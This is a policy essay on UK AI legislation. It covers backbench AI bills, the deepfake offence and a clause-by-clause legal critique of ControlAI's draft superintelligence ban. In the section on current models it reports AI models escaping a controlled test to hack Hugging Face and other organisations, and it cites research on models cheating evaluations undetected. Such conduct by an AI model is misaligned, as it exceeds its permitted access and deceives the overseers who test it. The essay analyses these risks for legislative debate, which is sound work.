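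His bill was narrower than Holmes's and followed a Canadian directive already in use. Public bodies would have had to assess an algorithmic system before deploying it, publish details and tell people when it had helped to decide their case. Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024) records the examples he gave. In 2020, after Covid stopped exams, some students, particularly those from poorer areas, lost their university places because of an algorithm that estimated A-level and GCSE grades. The same year, the Home Office stopped using an algorithm to sort visa applications after campaigners challenged it as racially biased.

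Baroness Jones, the minister, replied that government departments already had to publish records of their algorithmic tools under a policy, which ministers could test and revise more easily than a law. Clement-Jones said only nine records seemed to have appeared since the scheme began in 2022. By the time his bill passed the Lords, the government had published another 24, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025). The policy had therefore begun to work without a new law, although a future government could abandon it without asking Parliament.

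Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, but it made less progress than the first time. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no stage after the first reading in the Lords.

### How the deepfake offence became law

Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill to make it an offence to create sexually explicit images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes (realistic images that software has generated or altered). Her bill did not become law, but she got much of what she wanted. Days after peers debated it, she proposed its text as an amendment to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* lists a Liberal Democrat, a Labour peer and a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party) as co-signatories.

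Ministers had planned to create an offence in a later bill on crime and policing. On 28 January 2025 they agreed to use the data bill instead and to follow Owen's approach on many points, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)* (2025). A week later they presented an offence based on consent, regardless of the creator's purpose. They had also widened the range of images it covered, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025). Owen still objected that a court could not send someone to prison for creating an image, though it could for taking one without consent.

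The offence is now in section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which also covers asking someone else to create an image. But ministers did not bring it into force for months. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, says they acted after a controversy over sexualised images made with Grok, an AI tool on the social network X. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter* (2026).

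The previous government had announced an offence in April 2024, and Labour had promised one in its manifesto, so Owen did not have to persuade ministers that there should be one. Her bill and amendment helped get the offence into an earlier government bill and influenced its wording.

Clement-Jones tried the same tactic with less success. He proposed amendments to the data bill on the same issues as his own bill, but ministers did not accept that public bodies needed a legal duty to carry out the assessments he proposed. The outcomes most likely differed because ministers had already promised to act on deepfakes. One success is weak evidence of how often the tactic works.

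### What AI adds to the usual difficulty

A general AI bill involves many departments and regulators because businesses and public bodies use AI for many purposes. Lord Young of Cookham cited education, where the Department for Education, the schools inspectorate, the exams regulator and the universities regulator all have a role. He had looked for a full list of regulators in the White Paper and found none. Holmes, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, conceded that "relevant" was doing "quite heavy lifting" in his phrase "relevant regulators", and said a full list would help everyone.

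Whitley's bill would have changed data protection, employment and equality law. Each additional department that has to agree can object or ask for more time. Unlike a minister, a backbencher usually has no officials to settle these disagreements.

A promise of government legislation also gives ministers a reason to turn down anyone else's bill. In May 2024 Lord Leong, speaking for Labour in opposition, told peers that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation" of AI. In February 2025, as a government whip, he answered Clement-Jones by pointing to the existing transparency policy. Conservative and Labour ministers alike said they agreed with the aims of these bills but did not support the text.

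Camrose, by then in opposition, complained that the term "algorithmic" in Clement-Jones's bill could cover processes that had nothing to do with computers. He also thought it impractical to assess every update, since some systems change daily. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, pointed out that AI companies regularly replace their models, and that a new version can answer the same question quite differently. Even a careful assessment made before a public body bought a system could be out of date a few months later.

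Holmes tried to keep his bill up to date by letting ministers amend several parts of it through regulations, without a new Act. But they could not have changed the definition of AI this way, though it was among the parts most likely to need changing. The powers also depended heavily on ministers' goodwill, because ministers could have dissolved the AI Authority after consulting whomever they thought appropriate and getting the approval of both Houses.

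The Earl of Erroll, another crossbencher, suggested that the law should regulate outcomes, because nobody can reliably control how these systems work. The deepfake offence does this. It depends on what the image appears to show and whether the person consented, so a court does not have to decide whether the software counts as AI.

Sobel's bill would ban superintelligent systems before anyone has built one, so it cannot rely on outcomes in the same way. Companies and courts would have to know in advance which research was illegal.

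## What the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would do

ControlAI's draft would ban superintelligence and regulate work that might lead to it. Major suppliers of AI computing power would have to record who used it, and developers would have to take precautions against improving certain dangerous skills. Anyone who deliberately tried to automate AI research could go to prison for life. The Home Secretary would enforce these rules and would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

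### How the draft came about

ControlAI began briefing UK lawmakers on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI in November 2024. It says it has since briefed more than 150 of them and the Prime Minister's office. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says the group drafted a full bill with parliamentary lawyers, presented it to No. 10 and offered it to any lawmaker willing to sponsor it. The group called its proposal "surgical", meaning that it targeted superintelligence and not AI in general.

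On its page about the bill, ControlAI names one lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as having supported the drafting. His support could have ranged from writing clauses to commenting on them, and it does not show that he favours the policy.

The bill's basic design was public well before Sobel's speech. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* called for a law that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal and set up a regulatory regime to enforce the ban. In June 2026, ControlAI was still inviting parliamentarians to table its bill, with an endorsement from the broadcaster Stephen Fry. Sobel announced that summer that he would introduce a bill in September.

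The clause numbers and wording below come from the 42-clause version that ControlAI had online in May, not the one it released on 7 September. The two versions appear similar. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons and Mondaq (2026) quoted in September differs from the May version only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". Pinsent Masons' summary of the offences and the treaty duty also matches the May text. Other details may have changed.

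### What counts as superintelligence

Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This covers chatbots and most other products of machine learning. Clause 3 narrows the bill by setting two conditions for an "artificial superintelligence system".

The system must be able to cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom, and that ability must come from being able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

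If a fault in the AI software that balances the electricity grid blacked out half the country, the damage would be serious. The software would still not be superintelligent under clause 3, because it would not have caused the blackout by defeating the authorities. A system that could shut down the grid and prevent the police and intelligence services from stopping it would probably meet both conditions.

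Under Clause 3, a system counts as superintelligent only if it could overcome the state. The clause does not mention intelligence, so even a system that outperformed every living scientist would fall outside the definition without that ability, while one that was good only at cyberattacks might fall within it. The definition in Bernie Sanders's American bill is based on cognitive performance.

The definition also differs from the one Sobel and ControlAI had used a few months earlier in their "kill switch" amendment, which *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* dates to 18 March 2026. As ControlAI quotes it, the amendment covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Clause 3 does not require a system to act autonomously, so a cyberweapon under a hostile group's full control could count as superintelligence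 if it was powerful enough to defeat the police. In his speech, Sobel described something narrower, a "rogue power" inside British data centres and "under no one's command".

ControlAI does not explain in its introduction to the draft why it defined superintelligence by what a system can do. The main advantage is that the law does not need a technical threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Such a limit is easy to check but soon goes out of date. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100 units of computing power to train today, and Parliament sets the limit at 100. If developers later learned to train the same system with ten units, they could build it without reaching the limit. Clause 3 would still cover it, though developers would find it harder to tell in advance whether they were breaking the law.

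### Resources, skills and accelerants

Most of the draft bill deals with precursors to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would monitor resources, require developers to limit certain capabilities of their AI systems, and prosecute anyone pursuing a research goal that the draft calls an "accelerant". Regulations would set out the details.

A precursor resource is a measurable and essential input to a process that contributes to developing superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one, which the draft limits to chips and systems designed or set up mainly for AI work. This would include a data centre full of AI chips but not an ordinary office computer. The Home Secretary could add other resources, such as large collections of training data.

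Clause 5 lists four precursor skills:

- cyberattack, meaning breaking into computer systems or networks without authorisation
- manipulation, meaning persuading or deceiving people into acts that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public or national security
- acquiring money, meaning getting hold of enough assets, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff
- developing high-risk technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and vehicles or robots that can cause physical harm

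The manipulation skill does not include persuading people to express opinions that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. A chatbot would not show this skill by talking someone into supporting a political party, but it might by talking someone into poisoning a neighbour.

An AI system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". A system that plans a break-in is still acting independently if a person merely types in the commands it dictates, but not if a security engineer chooses the target and directs each important step. In general, a person can help as long as they only follow the system's instructions.

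An accelerant is a scientific or technological goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as an accelerant. In this research, AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing AI, such as choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data and designing AI chips.

Researchers could still use AI if they kept control of the research. The ban would apply where an AI system determines or strongly influences the direction or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved that direction or those methods before each main stage. A laboratory could let an AI system propose an experiment for a researcher to check and approve, but could not let it choose and run a month of experiments unsupervised.

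Ministers could extend these lists without a new Act. Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argued for this kind of upkeep in an online discussion of the campaign, writing that a ban "isn't a one-and-done" and that the people and institutions enforcing it must keep up with the technology.

Both Houses would have to approve before a minister could add a new skill, but a new resource would be added unless either House voted against it. ControlAI probably meant new accelerants to need approval too, but clause 6(5) mistakenly cites itself instead of clause 6(4), which contains the power to add them. Unless a court corrected this mistake, a minister could create a crime punishable by life imprisonment without a vote in Parliament.

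### The offences

The draft creates the following main offences. Its ban applies to the Crown as well as to companies.

| Offence | Clause | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or making its development easier, intentionally or recklessly | 7 | Life imprisonment for an individual; for a company, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system | 9 | The same |
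| Intentionally pursuing an accelerant | 14 | The same |
| Failing to take a required precaution without a reasonable excuse | 13 | A fine, with the maximum set by regulations |
| Giving false information or destroying records to conceal something | 19 | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Obstructing an inspector, or failing to comply with a notice or emergency direction | 30 | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

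Clause 7 covers attempts to build superintelligence and also work designed to make a material improvement in a precursor skill. Suppose a company deliberately trained a model to break into networks on its own, so that banks could use it to test their defences. The company would appear to commit the offence even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

It could not defend itself by showing that it meant to do good, that it had followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a minor part of research with another purpose.

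Developers would also have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident, and the Home Secretary would specify the precautions in regulations. They would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that builds a precursor skill during training. They would also have to look for harmless abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones, as skill at finding software bugs might help with hacking.

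Before making these regulations, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment of the threats, explaining how each precaution would reduce them and showing that the precautions were no more restrictive than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review the assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk that its work would improve a precursor skill, so a small firm making a tool to sort invoices should have much less to do than a company training a large general model.

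### How a developer could be reckless

A developer who never meant to advance superintelligence could still commit the clause 7 offence by being reckless. Clause 8 would require the prosecution to prove that the work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence or making it easier to develop. It would also have to prove that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

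The risk would be hard to prove because nobody has built a superintelligent system and experts disagree about how someone might. Clause 8(2) therefore requires the court to presume a substantial risk if the work has produced, or is materially connected with, a material improvement in a precursor skill. The prosecution would have to prove the improvement, but not that it brought superintelligence closer.

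For example, a company might train a model to repair software faults without intending to make it better at hacking. If tests then showed that the model could break into networks that earlier models could not, the court would presume that the training had carried a substantial risk.

The company had also skipped the data filtering that the regulations required. Under clause 8(3), this omission would be enough to prove recklessness if it was materially connected with the risk, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The prosecution could therefore win by proving that the model had improved and that the company had skipped a relevant precaution.

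If the company had taken every required precaution, the court would still presume the risk, but the prosecution would have to show that a reasonable developer would have stopped. The court would consider how foreseeable the risk was, whether the company had ignored warnings and whether it had taken extra precautions. Under the draft, these precautions would count only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligent system from being built, not to control one afterwards.

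Clause 8(3) lets a company respond with its own evidence, but clause 8(2) does not specify whether a company can. If it cannot, the company would have no way to show that its model's improved hacking skills had created no real risk of superintelligence.

Skipping the data filtering would be an offence under clause 13, punishable only by a fine. If the model's hacking skills also improved, the same omission could help to convict the company's staff under clause 7, which would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

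### Fines, forfeiture and personal liability

For the most serious offences, a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. The maximum fine would be £18 million for a company with a turnover of £100 million, and £5 billion for one with a turnover of £50 billion.

The £18 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below £180 million. A start-up with no sales could therefore face a fine large enough to close it.

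If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover. The maximum would be about £13,700 a day for the smaller company and £6.85 million for the larger one, or about £411,000 and £205 million over 30 days.

The court would also have to order the company to forfeit anything relevant to the offence that it had used to develop or run a superintelligent system. This includes trained models, datasets, source code, research records, backups and hardware. The court would then have to order these items destroyed, except any that investigators needed to keep. The clause has no exception for equipment that belongs to someone else, such as a data centre that rented computing power to the company.

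The American proposal would punish companies more harshly. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says they would be subject to "the corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. The proposal would also create a federal agency to monitor advanced AI systems. ControlAI's draft leaves enforcement to the Home Secretary, who could delegate it to an existing public authority.

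Life imprisonment is the maximum sentence. Under the draft, judges would have to consider the offender's seniority and control over the work, any steps they took to reduce the risk, and any cooperation with the authorities. A chief executive who ordered an illegal project should therefore expect a longer sentence than an engineer who worked on it.

Both could still be guilty. Clause 22 treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in it, as having committed the offence too. "Person" includes companies, so employees could be liable for a company's offence. To use the clause's defence, an employee would have to show all of the following:

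- they did not intend to take part in work that might amount to or contribute to an offence
- they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so
- they took all reasonable steps to avoid it

An engineer who was told only that she was improving a customer service chatbot might be able to show all three. A colleague who carried on working after seeing test results that suggested the model could hack into networks would struggle to show the second. Objecting to his manager first might help him show the third, but not the second, because he would still have known.

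### Encouraging people to report

Someone who discovered partway through a project that the work might be illegal could therefore have good reason to keep quiet. Clauses 23 and 24 are meant to change that by requiring the Home Secretary to set up systems for self-reporting and whistleblowing.

The self-reporting system would cover people and companies whose work had produced an unintended result. They would have to show that they had taken specified measures to avoid committing an offence. A person who gave the authorities useful information about someone else's offence could also have their own liability reduced, if they came forward before they were under investigation.

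The bill would give whistleblowers a secure and anonymous way to contact law enforcement. If they had acted in good faith and taken reasonable steps to prevent the offence, they could not be prosecuted "under this Part". Retaliating against whistleblowers would be a crime.

The words "under this Part" leave a gap in this protection, because the whistleblowing clause is in Part 4, on enforcement, while the offences of developing superintelligence and pursuing accelerants are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the immunity would protect an engineer who had concealed records but not one who had helped to build the illegal system. ControlAI almost certainly did not intend this, and replacing "Part" with "Act" would fix it.

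### Monitoring and inspections

The Home Secretary could designate suppliers of computing power as "regulated resource providers", starting with those that supplied a significant share of the national total. Each provider would have to keep a register of its customers, recording how much computing power they received and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. It would also have to report regularly on its total capacity and on its largest customers.

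Every supplier, whether or not the Home Secretary had designated it, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its computing power to commit an offence. The Home Secretary would publish guidance on warning signs, which might include a sudden order for a very large number of AI chips from a company that gave no convincing reason. A supplier that broke the monitoring rules without a reasonable excuse would face a civil penalty, for which the draft sets no maximum.

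Clause 25 would allow inspectors to enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems. They would not need to suspect an offence to inspect regulated suppliers or developers with monitoring duties. To inspect anyone else, they would need authorisation from the Home Secretary, who must have reasonable grounds to suspect illegal development of superintelligence or work on an accelerant. The clause does not require a court warrant, but it excludes premises used mainly as a private home.

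Inspectors could prevent a company from watching or recording their tests and from keeping the detailed results. The Home Secretary could publish only general conclusions. This would make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass the next inspection without making it safer.

The UK's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, but developers take part voluntarily. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, criticised this arrangement in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence and security think tank RUSI. He argued that the institute could not protect the country if someone developed a superintelligent system. The draft bill would make testing compulsory but does not assign it to the institute.

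### Stopping work in progress

Under clause 26, the Home Secretary could halt a project before any trial by issuing a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that the company had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

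Under clause 29, the Home Secretary could also give an emergency direction to a company that had broken no rules. The power would apply if a precursor skill in one of the company's systems had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. For example, if a model that had passed every required check unexpectedly became able to break into military networks, the Home Secretary could order its developer to switch it off while officials investigated.

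An emergency direction could last up to six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary would have to review the evidence and give Parliament a statement of the reasons. A suspension notice would have to state its duration, but the draft sets no maximum.

The draft does not create a right to appeal to a court against either order. A company could still ask for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a minister acted lawfully, but it would have to comply in the meantime unless the judge suspended the order.

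### The duty to seek a treaty

Like ControlAI, Browne wants the UK to ban superintelligence at home first, then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. He believes every government could support a ban in principle, because none would benefit from a technology nobody could control.

Clause 32 would require the Home Secretary to "seek to secure" a worldwide ban. This is a duty to try, so the Home Secretary would not break the law if other countries refused. The agreement establishing the ban should include inspections to check compliance and measures to persuade other countries to join. The draft gives the duty to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Office normally leads on treaties.

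The Home Secretary would also have to discuss the risks with other governments, including the UK's Five Eyes intelligence partners: the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An annual report to Parliament would describe progress in the negotiations and the risks from AI development abroad. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating aims and the international forums it might use.

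A British ban could not prevent another country from developing superintelligence, so clause 34 requires emergency plans for that possibility. The plans would cover how the armed forces, police and intelligence services would respond, and how to keep the government and essential services running. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence services, would receive the full plans. Parliament as a whole would see only a summary that left out anything harmful to national security.

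In his article for PoliticsHome, Sobel conceded that the bill might not produce a treaty by itself, but said it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

### Where and when the ban would apply

The offences would cover only work done in the UK. Under clause 38, work counts as done in the UK if a substantial part of the technical, computing, operational or organisational steps takes place there, even if the rest takes place abroad.

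The bill would not stop an American company from training a model entirely in Texas. If the company's London office designed the model and managed the training, the work would probably be covered even though the computers were in Texas. A manager in California could commit an offence by directing illegal work in London. The separate ban on operating superintelligent systems would apply if the company ran its Texas model in a British data centre and the model met the definition of superintelligence.

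ControlAI's draft has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting the ban. Browne says he signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there was widespread public consent and scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. Under the draft, development would remain illegal even if both conditions were met, unless Parliament passed another Act.

The ban would take effect three months after Royal Assent, but no one could be prosecuted for pursuing an accelerant until the Home Secretary had listed at least one in regulations. The draft requires the list to include automated AI research but sets no deadline for adding it.

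The Home Secretary would have six months from Royal Assent to set up the self-reporting and whistleblowing systems. For up to three months, an engineer could therefore face a life sentence for helping to develop superintelligence before the protection for reporting it was in place.

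## Whether the ban could be applied

Nobody has built a system that could defeat the British state, so the first prosecutors to use ControlAI's draft would have to rely on tests and expert opinion about what a system could do. The draft avoids much of this difficulty by also punishing earlier steps that are easier to prove, such as training a model to be better at hacking. However, companies may have ordinary commercial reasons for taking those steps.

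### Proving what a system could do

A jury can convict only if it is sure of guilt, so to convict someone of operating a superintelligent system under clause 9, it would have to be sure that the system "can" do serious damage to national security by overcoming the authorities. Nobody could safely run the most direct test, which is to let the system attack the police and see whether it overcomes them.

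Inspectors could run a smaller test under clause 25. If they copied a police force's network onto isolated computers and the AI system took control of it in two days, that would be good evidence about the network but weaker evidence that the system could overcome the force itself. Real officers might notice the attack, disconnect the computers and fall back on radios. One credible defence expert could raise enough doubt by pointing this out.

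Test results can also mislead, because a model might score highly only by finding a flaw in the test. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes research by the AI Security Institute on "cheating", in which a model goes outside its task or breaks rules it has been given. The research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

The court would also have to interpret the wording of clause 3. The clause lists the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services "and" police forces, but does not specify whether a system must be able to overcome one of them or all four. One of its verbs, "circumvent", is much weaker than "neutralise". Software that helped smugglers avoid patrols would circumvent the police, and only the requirement of serious damage to national security would keep it outside the ban.

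The court would also have to decide what counts as one system. Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems", but clause 3 refers to "an AI system", and a single agent from a swarm may be harmless. The clause probably covers a swarm whose agents work together, though a defendant who ran only some of them would dispute that.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent in law also depends on the state's defences. If the government fixed the weaknesses it could exploit, the system might no longer meet the legal definition, even though nobody had changed its software.

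ControlAI could reply that criminal law does not normally require a disaster to have happened. Someone who builds a bomb commits an offence even if it never explodes, and experts tell the court what it would have done. A chemist can work that out from the bomb's materials, but there is no settled science of what would let an AI system overcome a government. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records an answer in the Lords in January that the definition of superintelligence and whether it is achievable were still under debate.

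ControlAI has a better reply in the precursor provisions. Under clause 7, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, no matter how far the system is from being able to defeat anyone. A prosecutor could prove what the work was designed to do from training plans, internal messages and test scores before and after it.

Those provisions do not help with clause 9. If a company in Britain ran a system that someone else had trained abroad, the prosecutor would still have to prove that the system was superintelligent. For a system already running, the Home Secretary's power to issue an emergency direction under clause 29 would probably matter more than the ban. The Home Secretary could act sooner, because a direction needs only a reasonable belief that one of the system's precursor skills threatens national security. Ignoring the direction without a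 reasonable excuse would be an offence, and much easier to prove than a breach of clause 9.

### Whether the draft covers current models

Some current models appear to have one precursor skill, the ability to break into computer networks independently. Mondaq reports that in July OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Mynet, nobody had told them to do this, and at first nobody knew they had. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. In September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which is above "High" on the company's own scale.

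The draft would not make it illegal to own or sell these models, because clause 9 covers only systems able to defeat a state, and a model that can hack into a company is not necessarily able to do that. It would restrict the development of the next version. A developer that set out to improve a model's ability to hack independently would commit the clause 7 offence. A developer that only wanted a model that was better at programming might improve its hacking by accident, and the developer's defence would then depend heavily on the precautions it had taken.

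It is unclear what an improvement should be measured against. Clause 13 calls an improvement "material" if an expert would see a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity". A start-up's first model might be able to hack a little, but much less well than models anyone can download. That would be a large increase over the untrained system but no increase over what is already available.

The clause 13 definition also applies only to clause 13. Clauses 7 and 8, which carry the life sentence, use the same phrase and refer to clause 5, which does not define it. A committee could apply one definition to the whole bill and measure improvements against the best models already available. This would protect the start-up but would also let every company catch up with the most dangerous model on the market.

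The skill of acquiring money is broader still, because it covers a system that can independently control enough money to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", with no minimum amount. A trading program that learns from the market and makes £50 a day could pay for a rented server. A bank that deliberately improved such a program would appear to risk the same maximum penalty as a company trying to build superintelligence.

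Defence research has a similar problem. The fourth skill includes independently designing weapons and unmanned vehicles, and the ban binds the Crown. A Ministry of Defence project to have AI design drones without human direction would therefore be illegal. Miotti says the campaign is not about AI in general, which he calls vital for defence. The draft would need an exemption or a much higher threshold to match that description.

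Persuasion is less of a problem. The draft covers only the ability to persuade people to commit seriously harmful acts, and only if that ability does not depend much on the particular act. A company that trained a chatbot to sell more insurance would not be trying to improve this ability. It might do so by accident, since training a chatbot to sell may also make it better at fraud, but taking the required precautions would give the company some protection.

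ControlAI can point out that clause 13 requires the burden of those precautions to be proportionate to the risk. That protects the insurance company better than the bank, because the proportionality requirement does not limit the offence of deliberately improving a skill. Clause 5 says that progress in a precursor skill should be a sign that superintelligence is getting closer, and the bank could argue that better trading is not such a sign. But the same clause requires the Home Secretary to list the skill, so a court would be reluctant to ignore it.

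### A London laboratory run by AI agents

Suppose a laboratory in London wants to train its next model more cheaply. It gives a group of AI agents a budget and a target. Over a fortnight, the agents propose 400 experiments, choose which to run, train small models and use the results to plan the next batch. The researchers read a weekly summary.

Clause 6 covers AI systems that carry out AI research with "material autonomy". The agents chose the methods, and nobody approved them before each stage, so the laboratory appears to meet the test. If the Home Secretary had listed automated AI research in regulations, the laboratory would be committing the clause 14 offence. The prosecution would not have to show that the new model was dangerous.

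Under the wording, an accelerant is an objective, in this case enabling AI to do AI research. The laboratory's lawyer could therefore argue that its objective was a cheaper model and that it merely used agents that could already do research. A court might well reject this, since the offence would otherwise exclude much of the conduct it is meant to cover, but judges tend to read a criminal law narrowly when it has two possible meanings.

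The laboratory could avoid the risk altogether by hiring someone to approve each batch. Clause 6 requires a person's approval in advance but does not require the person to understand the experiments. A manager might satisfy it by clicking "approve" on 50 experiments in ten seconds. Clause 5 prevents this for precursor skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", and a committee could copy those words into clause 6.

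A judge sentencing someone under clause 14 would find no clear penalty in the draft. Clause 17 sets the life sentence for offences in Part 2, but clause 14 is in Part 3. Clause 18 should connect the two, but it cites "section 14(1)", and clause 14 has no subsections. A court would probably read this as a reference to the whole of clause 14, which contains only one offence.

A prosecutor could also avoid the problem by using clause 7, which treats work on an accelerant as helping to develop superintelligence. Clause 17 applies directly to clause 7, so clause 14 adds little except a second way to impose the same sentence.

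The laboratory might even keep its results. The forfeiture rules cover items used to develop "an ASI system" or produced by that work, so if the cheaper model was far from superintelligent, the laboratory could argue that the rules did not apply.

Real laboratories are moving towards this way of working. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People still supervised it, but the figure does not show how often a person approved the next step, which would determine whether the same work was legal in London.

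In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to the American magazine Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This supports ControlAI's reason for targeting automated research, but it also means that the ban would interfere with work that companies now find very valuable.

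### Life sentences and the burden of proof

In English criminal law, a person is normally reckless only if they were aware of a risk and took it unreasonably. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, restored this rule for criminal damage in *R v G* in 2003. Clause 8 is harsher because a developer who "failed to give due consideration" to a risk could be reckless without having noticed it.

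A person could be convicted under clause 8 even if nobody was hurt and the system never came close to superintelligence. A supporter of the draft could compare the offence with gross negligence manslaughter, which also carries up to life imprisonment and does not require the defendant to have noticed the danger, but manslaughter requires a death.

The presumption of risk in clause 8(2) is also hard on defendants whose work has improved a precursor skill. If they cannot challenge it, the prosecution must still prove that they acted unreasonably, as ControlAI could fairly point out, but no longer has to prove the risk. It would be more honest to make recklessly improving a precursor skill a separate offence and let MPs decide whether it deserves a life sentence. Alternatively, the draft could allow evidence to the contrary, as it does in clause 8(3).

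Individual employees face a further difficulty because they must "show" that they meet every condition of the clause 22 defence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with cocaine said he had not known what was in his bag, and the drugs law put the burden of proving this on him. Most of the House of Lords judges thought that a defendant facing a possible life sentence should only have to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and that the prosecution should then have to disprove it.

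A court would probably read clause 22 the same way. Judges have allowed the full burden to fall on defendants for some lesser offences, such as being drunk in charge of a car. Another, practical argument for clause 22 is that engineers know better than any prosecutor what their managers told them. The lighter burden would still address this by requiring the engineer to give some evidence first.

Regulations would define many of the terms on which a life sentence depends. Under clause 39, regulations take effect unless either House votes against them, except where the draft bill requires a vote in favour. The regulations listing the first four precursor skills and those setting the precautions can take effect this way without a vote. Skipping a precaution can be enough to prove recklessness, so a life sentence could depend partly on a rule that MPs never voted on.

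Drugs law partly supports this method. Ministers can add a substance to the controlled list by order, and supplying a Class A drug carries up to life imprisonment. However, both Houses must approve the order, and people know exactly what they cannot sell because the chemical is named. "Material improvement" is much less precise. Requiring both Houses to approve every regulation that defines an offence would provide the same parliamentary check, but it would not make the term more precise.

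### Mistakes a committee would correct

A committee can correct a wrong clause number in minutes, but some mistakes in the draft affect who could be punished or inspected.

| Clause | Mistake | Effect if nobody corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| 6(3) and 6(5) | Each cites itself | Uncertainty about what counts as autonomous research and how ministers can add accelerants |
| 18 | Cites 14(1), which does not exist | Uncertainty about the sentence for pursuing an accelerant |
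| 20 | Cites 13(7), but the offence is in 13(9) | No clear penalty for skipping a precaution |
| 25(2)(a) | Cites 12(9), which gives suppliers no duties | Inspectors may be unable to check whether every supplier reports suspicious customers |
| 25(2)(b) | Cites 14(1) and omits clause 9 | Suspicion that someone is running a superintelligent system is not a ground for inspection |
| 34(3)(a) | Cites clause 36 for a definition in clause 35 | Uncertainty about when ministers must review emergency plans |

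One formatting mistake probably explains both errors in clause 6. The duty to list automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of subsection (1), in the middle of a definition. If it were a separate subsection (2), each later subsection would move down by one and the two references would be correct. That would make it easier for a court to conclude that Parliament must approve new accelerants.

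The omission of clause 9 from the inspection powers is more serious, because correcting a number would not fix it. Inspectors could still enter premises belonging to a regulated supplier or a developer with duties under clause 13, but they might have no power to enter the offices of an ordinary company that had obtained a superintelligent system from abroad.

These mistakes are in the May text. Pinsent Masons quoted a slightly different version of clause 3 in September, which suggests that someone edited the draft over the summer, so ControlAI may have corrected the mistakes.

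### A model trained in Texas

Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas, using engineers and computers there. Five people in its London office write no code, but they set the model's objectives, which include hacking without human help, and approve each stage of training.

Clause 38 requires "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps to take place in the UK. If a substantial part of the organisational steps is enough, the London team's decisions probably meet this test. If the court has to weigh all the steps together, decisions made by five people may seem minor compared with months of training in Texas.

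Clause 38 lists "setting or approval of technical objectives" as a sign that someone directed the work, but the list applies only to people who direct activities in the UK. It would help to convict a manager in Texas who set objectives for a laboratory in London, but it does not cover a manager in London who directs work in Texas.

A prosecutor would do better to charge the London staff for their own work. Clause 7 does not require the resulting system to be in the UK, and the staff's own work, setting the objectives, all took place in London. On this reading, they could face life imprisonment even if the training in Texas was legal.

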